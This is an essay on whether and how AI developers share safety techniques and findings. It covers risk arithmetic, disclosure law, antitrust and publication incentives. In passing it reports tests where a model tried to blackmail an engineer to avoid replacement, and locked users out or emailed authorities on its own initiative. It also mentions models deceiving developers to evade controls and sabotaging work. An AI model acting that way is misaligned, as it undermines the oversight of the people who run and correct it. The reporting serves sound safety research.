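Suppose a developer invents a training method that makes models both safer and more capable. Ten cautious companies would each have a 60 per cent chance of adopting it properly, and doing so would remove 0.5 points of risk. The better performance would add 0.1 points whether or not the company adopted the method properly. Sharing the method would therefore reduce expected risk by 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.2 points per company, or 2.0 points in total.

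There are also five incautious companies. Proper adoption would remove a full point of risk from each, because they are more dangerous to begin with, but each has only a 10 per cent chance of adopting the method properly. The better performance would add 0.3 points of risk at each company. Each therefore contributes 0.1 × 1 − 0.3 = −0.2 points to the expected reduction in risk, or −1.0 for all five.

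Publishing the method gains 1.0 points, so it beats secrecy. Sharing it only with the cautious companies gains 2.0, which beats both, but only if the developer can prevent leaks. The numbers are invented. Changing them shows which facts a developer would most need to find out:

- **Leaks.** An incautious company that obtains the method secretly may take the performance and ignore the safety. If all five do so, they add 1.5 points of risk. Private sharing is then better than publishing only if the chance of such a leak is below two thirds.
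- **Adoption.** Publication lets anyone test and improve the method. If private sharing cuts the cautious companies' chance of adopting it from 60 to 40 per cent, their total gain falls to 1.0, the same as from publishing.
- **Mistaken trust.** If two of the ten supposedly cautious companies are really incautious, private sharing gains 1.2 points instead of 2.0.
- **Independent discovery.** If there is an 80 per cent chance that everyone would soon have found the performance gain anyway, publishing adds only a fifth as much risk. The incautious companies' total then becomes +0.2, and publishing beats private sharing by 3.0 points to 2.8.

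Christiano defended RLHF partly by arguing that others would have discovered it independently. If others would have found the whole method at the same time, publishing it makes little difference either way. The case for publishing is strongest when rivals would have found the profitable part by themselves but missed the safety part.

A commercial benefit is a reason for caution mainly when a recipient can get it without the safety benefit. In the example, an incautious company usually adopts the part of the method that improves performance and leaves out the part that improves safety. If the method only worked as a whole, the company would have a commercial reason to adopt the safety part too. With an 80 per cent chance of adoption, the company's contribution would change from −0.2 to +0.5 points.

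Adding up the risks from different companies is only an approximation, because those risks may overlap. The test also can't compare harms of different kinds. A training method that helps a government censor its critics may not affect the risk of catastrophe, so the developer has to consider the harm from censorship separately.

### Four pieces of information

The next table applies the test to four examples, again with invented numbers. The wrongdoers column covers people who would gain access only if the developer published, and who would never adopt a safety measure. The training method is the one from the example above. Its entry for wrongdoers is zero because the table assumes only large companies could use it.

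| Information | Ten cautious companies | Five incautious companies | Wrongdoers | Publish to all | Cautious only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident report without attack details | 10 × (0.6 × 0.2 − 0.02) = +1.0 | 5 × (0.2 × 0.4 − 0.02) = +0.3 | −0.1 | +1.2 | +1.0 |
| Training method that improves performance | 10 × (0.6 × 0.5 − 0.1) = +2.0 | 5 × (0.1 × 1 − 0.3) = −1.0 | 0 | +1.0 | +2.0 |
| Full demonstration of a dangerous capability | 10 × (0.5 × 0.4 − 0.1) = +1.0 | 5 × (0.1 × 0.4 − 0.12) = −0.4 | −1.0 | −0.4 | +1.0 |
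| Weights of a frontier model | 10 × (0.5 × 0.2 − 0.2) = −1.0 | 5 × (0.1 × 0.2 − 0.6) = −2.9 | −4.0 | −7.9 | −1.0 |

An incident report does well because its lesson is usually easy to separate from the details of the attack. A company can learn to leave its monitors on during tests without being told which software flaw an agent used. The calculation also understates the benefit, because it omits regulators, customers and the owners of affected systems, who can act on the report too. If the flaw is still open, the developer should tell the people who can fix it before publishing the report.

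For the training method, the result depends heavily on guesses about leaks and independent discovery. A developer could do better by publishing the parts that matter for safety and leaving out engineering that only makes the model faster or more skilful. If it can't separate them, it should at least measure the performance gain before deciding. A large gain that rivals seem unlikely to find soon would favour private sharing, while a small or obvious one would favour publication.

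A demonstration of a dangerous capability usually contains a finding that a model can do something, perhaps confirmed by an outside evaluator, and the method testers used to get it to do so. If leaving out the method reduced the harm from wrongdoers from 1.0 to 0.2 points and changed nothing else, publishing would produce a net gain of 0.4 points instead of a net loss of 0.4. The full demonstration could still go to evaluators, government specialists and the people who maintain the threatened systems, since they have the most use for the details.

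Model weights are a poor choice for wide sharing because they contain the whole capability, and safeguards are easy to remove from them. According to CFG's *Can open weight models ever be safe*, copies of a released model spread quickly, and changing its behaviour takes little money or expertise. Thousands of altered models without their safeguards are already available on Hugging Face. A safety technique built into the weights therefore protects only against users who leave it in place. Even a cautious company gains little from having its own copy, since it could get most of the same benefit by testing the model on the developer's computers, and each extra copy is another that could be stolen.

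The numbers would be quite different for a weak or old model. If similar weights are already available, releasing another set adds little risk, and independent researchers benefit from a model they can take apart and retrain. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes several tiers of release, with openness depending on a rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety. For weights, that assessment has to cover the model with its safeguards removed, because some users will remove them.

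## What do AI developers share in practice, and what holds them back?

AI companies promised to share safety information before any law required it. In July 2023, seven of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed to the eight voluntary commitments in the Biden White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*. They promised to publish a report on each significant new model that was more powerful than the best existing ones, covering its limitations and safety tests. They also promised to set up or join a forum for telling one another and governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards.

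Within a week of the promise, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft announced the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit that Amazon and Meta later joined. But its members didn't sign an agreement to exchange information until March 2025, 20 months after the promise. Few details of how the exchange works are public, as Felstead notes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025).

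Companies usually publish their model reports, though sometimes late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its report about three weeks later.

An executive order of October 2023 required developers to give the US government their safety test results for any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

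### What the public gets

Most of what the public learns about a new model's safety comes from its system card, a report in which the developer describes its tests of the model and their results. Some developers also publish risk reports, which estimate how likely a model is to cause serious harm with its safeguards in place. In October 2025, Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. Anthropic removed some passages from the public version, but METR, which reviewed the report, saw a fuller version. This helps because public readers can't tell whether a passage was removed to protect a trade secret or to hide a weak argument.

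Developers have more freedom over research papers and accounts of incidents. They decide whether to write them and usually when to release them, although outsiders forced some of the 2026 disclosures.

Candour can also bring bad publicity. In May 2025, Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude 4 that in one test the model often tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. In other tests, where users were doing something seriously wrong and the instructions encouraged initiative, it sometimes locked them out of their systems or emailed journalists and the police. Anthropic called this concerning, but some critics treated it as a fault unique to Claude, or even as something Anthropic wanted. The next month, Anthropic tried similar scenarios on 16 leading models and found that models from every developer it tested sometimes behaved this way. Its competitors could have avoided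 such bad press by not publishing this kind of test.

### What rivals tell each other

Members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to exchange information about flaws in models and their safeguards, threats such as attempted misuse, and capabilities that could endanger the public. The agreement doesn't cover all frontier AI developers. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, isn't a member, and neither are any start-ups, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026).

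Even the Forum's members have avoided discussing some subjects. Chinese companies have used disguised accounts to collect large numbers of answers from American models and train their own models on them, a technique called distillation. To spot these campaigns, companies would need to compare suspicious accounts and patterns of use. But Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, testified in 2026 that fear of competition law had made members cautious about even discussing how to identify distillation, and that they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it".

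This is good evidence that legal fears are more than an excuse for secrecy. Every member loses money when a competitor copies its model cheaply, so we would expect members to cooperate on preventing this if they cooperated on anything. But Meserole's members would benefit from a legal exemption, so they have a reason to emphasise the problem.

OpenAI and Anthropic went further in 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's models and published the results. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models often refused to answer factual questions when they were unsure. Both companies tested only models that were already public. Lawfare suggests they may have feared legal trouble over unreleased ones. Testing a model before release would be more useful, because the developer could fix problems before the public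 used it.

Researchers from different companies also write papers together. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, 2026) was written by a group that included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Apollo Research and Redwood Research. It presents a mathematical framework that explains how traits spread when developers train a model by rewarding success. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same computing power, favours strategies that work in many settings, such as seeking reward. Publishing the paper made this result available to everyone, including companies that had no part in the work.

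The most recent talks are less open. On 15 September 2026 OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). He compared this to cooperation between airlines but gave no details of what they were exchanging.

Kolt and colleagues propose a more formal exchange, in which only developers that contribute safety information can receive it. Members would get test results, reports of incidents and near misses, and descriptions of safeguards, while only governments would see how developers train their models. This rewards companies for joining and stops others from benefiting without contributing. But unless members publish the lessons, as happens in American aviation, it also keeps safety information from the companies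 least likely to join, which may be the most dangerous.

### What evaluators and governments see

Since October 2026, six METR staff have had employee-like access at Anthropic, according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators*. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The assessors work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

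The scope of an evaluator's access may matter more than the redactions. If a company removes a paragraph, the evaluator still knows what was in it and can say whether the conclusion holds without it. But an evaluator can't warn anyone about records it never saw. The right to ask for a delay in publication is harmless if the company uses it to spend a week fixing a security flaw, but could be much more harmful if the company releases the model in the meantime, so the agreements should limit how long the delay can last.

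Governments get some early access too. Just Security describes an executive order that called for a voluntary 30-day government review of frontier models before release. A company that wanted to allow a longer review might worry about losing customers to rivals that didn't. Companies could solve this by agreeing on a longer period, but competition law might treat that as an agreement to restrict supply.

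A government must also be able to use the information it receives. Kolt and colleagues say the recipient needs good information security, technical expertise, independence and the power to act. They suggest sending some reports to specialised agencies, since officials who understand cyberattacks may know little about biology.

### What the law requires

The main American law on these disclosures is SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025. Its strictest rules apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and earn over $500 million a year. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their risk assessments and of how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using models inside the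 company.

Developers may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must say what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

The law defines such incidents narrowly. Losing control of a model counts if someone is injured or killed. If a model deceives its developer to get around controls, that counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent's break-in to a government website may therefore not qualify if nobody is hurt. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so the public mostly relies on an anonymised annual summary.

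The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Developers can show that they comply by signing and following the EU's voluntary code of practice. Companies that sign its safety chapter send the European Commission's AI Office a full safety framework and a report on each model, but they only have to publish summaries, and only where this helps to reduce the risks. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that they do.

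Congress hadn't passed a comparable law by early December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models:

- The FRONTIER Act, in its revised form, sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
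- The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions.

Earlier in the year, Anthropic proposed requiring developers to publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Developers would also have to hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from choosing the most lenient one.

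All these rules are about revealing danger or proving that a company manages it. The law has begun to require companies to share awareness of danger, as Karnofsky wanted. He also wanted them to share safety techniques widely, but neither SB 53 nor the European code requires a developer to publish a technique in enough detail for a competitor to use it.

### Is competition law a real obstacle?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a major US competition law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or restrict output, as illegal in themselves, whatever their purpose. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it.

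In July 2026, U.S. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which would protect some safety cooperation. The table compares the bill with Felstead's reading of current law.

| What companies do | Current law | The Schiff–Banks bill |
|---|---|---|
| One company decides by itself to publish or pause | Little risk, since it has made no agreement | No change |
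| Rivals exchange incident reports or test each other's models | Probably lawful under the rule of reason | Protected if they act in good faith to reduce a listed risk |
| Rivals exchange prices or costs | Risky, because it can help them collude | Not protected |
| Rivals promise to pause if a shared auditor finds a dangerous model | Risky, though they could argue for the rule of reason | Protected if they notify the Justice Department first |
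| Rivals agree directly to pause | Considerable risk of being illegal in itself | Protected if they notify the Justice Department first |
| Companies pause because a law requires it | Lawful | No change |

Competition law gives a company almost no reason not to publish a safety technique, because publishing doesn't involve an agreement with a competitor. The law mainly affects private exchanges between companies and joint delays.

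Sam Altman said in September that OpenAI wouldn't wait for an exemption before working with its rivals on safety, and Lehane added the next day that OpenAI didn't need one. They are probably right about exchanging test results, but their case is weaker if the talks include when to release models or how fast to improve them. Lawfare argues that a coordinated pause may be the most valuable safety measure available to the industry, but also the one most likely to cause legal trouble.

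Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google for triple damages on 18 September, alleging that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI down. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on press reports and the companies' own public statements. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow legal waiver, and the plaintiffs present this as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. The suit doesn't challenge the exchange of safety findings, but a cautious lawyer might still tell executives to say less in public about working together.

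Legal uncertainty can stop cooperation that a court would have allowed. Just Security reports that company lawyers can't give researchers blanket permission to call their counterparts at a rival, because whether an exchange is legal depends on its facts. The agencies that enforce competition law withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration in December 2024, and getting an official opinion on a particular plan often takes months. A researcher who has found a flaw in every developer's models may therefore decide not to tell the other developers.

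Companies had the same worry about sharing information on cyberattacks. In 2014 the agencies said that competition law shouldn't prevent it, and Congress added a legal exemption the following year. The Schiff–Banks bill copies that exemption and extends it to AI risks, including systems that people can no longer monitor or shut down. People who helped develop the proposal wrote the Just Security article, so it isn't neutral, but it is right that a promise from federal agencies wouldn't stop a private lawsuit.

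The bill would require companies to prove that they acted only to reduce a listed risk, with no more than an "insubstantial" part of the action serving another purpose. That could be hard to prove for a dual-use technique like RLHF. A company receiving information would need controls to limit other uses of it, but researchers can't forget an idea when they return to their ordinary work. The bill would also keep companies' notices of joint delays secret, so the public might not know that competitors had agreed to hold back a model.

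Most experts in a November survey opposed a formal exemption but thought agency guidance would help, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). One warned that industries have long used safety to justify standards that reduce competition. But the survey was about slowing the release of new capabilities, and the case against an exemption is weaker for sharing incident reports.

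Others suspect the companies' motives. The Trump administration called their request for an exemption "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) consider the request a ruse. These criticisms make most sense when companies want permission to restrict what they sell. Agencies could meanwhile publish a short list of safety information that competitors may exchange, without permitting them to slow down together.

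### Secrecy, liability and staff time

Commercial secrecy discourages publication more than competition law does, especially when the work is dual-use. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Former researchers said the company had also become reluctant to publish work that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than theirs.

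The UK AI Security Institute estimated in mid-2026 that openly available models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability, according to Just Security. A six-month embargo could therefore protect a company's whole lead. That makes sense for a capability, but withholding a safety technique for that long could mean that a rival trains and releases its next model without that technique.

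Legal liability gives companies a reason to keep quiet about failures, and the Schiff–Banks bill wouldn't change that, because it covers only competition law. The liability in the SAFE AI Act would give companies a stronger reason both to prevent harm and to conceal it. Lawmakers could reduce the temptation to conceal by making the penalty much larger for an incident a company hides than for one it reports promptly.

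Some safety work stays private because nobody has time to write it up. A lead researcher at Anthropic said in 2025 that staff there were generally very free to publish, but that teams weighed a paper's usefulness against the effort. Small improvements and failed experiments often aren't worth a full paper, but they may still save another company weeks of work, and a two-page note would often be enough. Lack of time is a less convincing excuse for withholding an important result, since a few weeks of writing is little work compared with training a frontier model.

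### Do companies hoard safety research?

Companies withhold some safety research, but nobody outside them knows how much. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that much of the company's safety work was unpublished. A former policy researcher there said that publishing required a growing number of approvals and that it was much harder to publish work on a problem without offering a solution. But another former employee remembered mostly free publication on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling very capable AI before the company disbanded it.

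A prominent Anthropic researcher said in 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even when this hurt it commercially, although it didn't publish everything. These are a few people's impressions, and some may be out of date. They show that approval rules and commercial worries affect publication, but not even roughly what share of their useful results companies withhold.

Withholding also differs from hoarding, which means keeping back useful safety work for the company's own advantage. A company might hoard to avoid an embarrassing headline or to sell its model as more reliable than the others. It might even keep back a safety technique until a regulator required a level of safety that competitors couldn't reach without it, so that they would have to stop selling their models. That would be risky, because a competitor could invent the technique in the meantime and get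 the credit. It would also leave other companies' models without the protection until the rule took effect.

Customer demand probably gives developers more reason to hoard some techniques than others. A business will pay for a model that doesn't delete its files, so a developer has a commercial reason not to share a method that prevents this. The business has much less reason to pay extra for a slightly lower chance of human extinction, because it would get only a tiny share of the benefit. Developers may therefore lose relatively little business by sharing the techniques that matter most for preventing catastrophe, unless those techniques also make the product more reliable.

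Some secrets spread even when developers try to keep them. A former OpenAI researcher said breakthroughs tend to spread informally. This probably helps companies whose employees live in the same city and change jobs often, but it won't help a developer in China much.

Evaluators inside each company could replace these anecdotes with a count. They could list the safety results that staff considered useful to others, then check six months later how many the company had published and why it had withheld the rest. A rule requiring companies to publish everything would be harder to enforce, because companies could relabel safety work as capability research or do less of it.

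### When does sharing pay?

Scientists have long faced a similar problem, since publishing intermediate results helps their rivals finish the project. In *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science* (2017), the philosopher Remco Heesen argued that even scientists who care only about credit have good reason to publish such results. "Communism" here is the sociologist Robert Merton's name for the norm of sharing discoveries.

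A simplified model shows how this might work for AI companies. Two equally fast companies are working on a project with two stages. The first stage produces a safety technique, which brings credit worth *c* to whoever publishes it first. The second produces a profitable system worth *v*. One company has just finished the first stage. If it publishes now, it gets the credit and has an even chance of winning the second stage:

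c + v/2

If it keeps the technique secret, there is an even chance that it will finish the second stage before its rival finishes the first, and win both prizes. Otherwise the rival publishes the technique and takes the credit, and they compete equally for the system. The secretive company can therefore expect

½(c + v) + ½(v/2) = c/2 + 3v/4

Publishing the first stage is better when its reward (c) is more than half the reward for the second stage (v). For academic scientists, the two stages might bring similar credit, so they should publish. For an AI company, the second stage might be a product worth billions, while publishing the first brings only a better reputation and some recruits.

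But the model leaves out the protection that an AI company gets from making its rival safer. If that protection is worth *d*, publishing is better when

c + 2d > v/2

Suppose the credit is worth $0.5 billion and the system $4 billion. Without the shared danger, the company should keep its secret, because 0.5 is less than 2. Now suppose the company is worth $500 billion, and publishing early would lower the chance of a disaster that destroys it by 0.2 percentage points. That protection is worth $1 billion, which brings the left side to 2.5, so the company should publish. If it thinks the reduction is only 0.1 points, the left side is 1.5 and it should keep the secret.

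These numbers are invented, but they show why companies with the same technique and the same greed might behave differently. A company that doesn't believe in the danger will set d to zero. The argument also works poorly for smaller accidents, since a company may gain customers when a rival fails embarrassingly. Even a worried company counts only the harm to itself, though a catastrophe would hurt billions of other people.

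Governments and funders can change the calculation by raising c. They could pay prizes for techniques that other developers adopt, or favour companies with a good publication record when they buy AI systems. The reward should depend on whether outsiders can reproduce the result. Otherwise, companies will have a reason to publish papers too vague to use.
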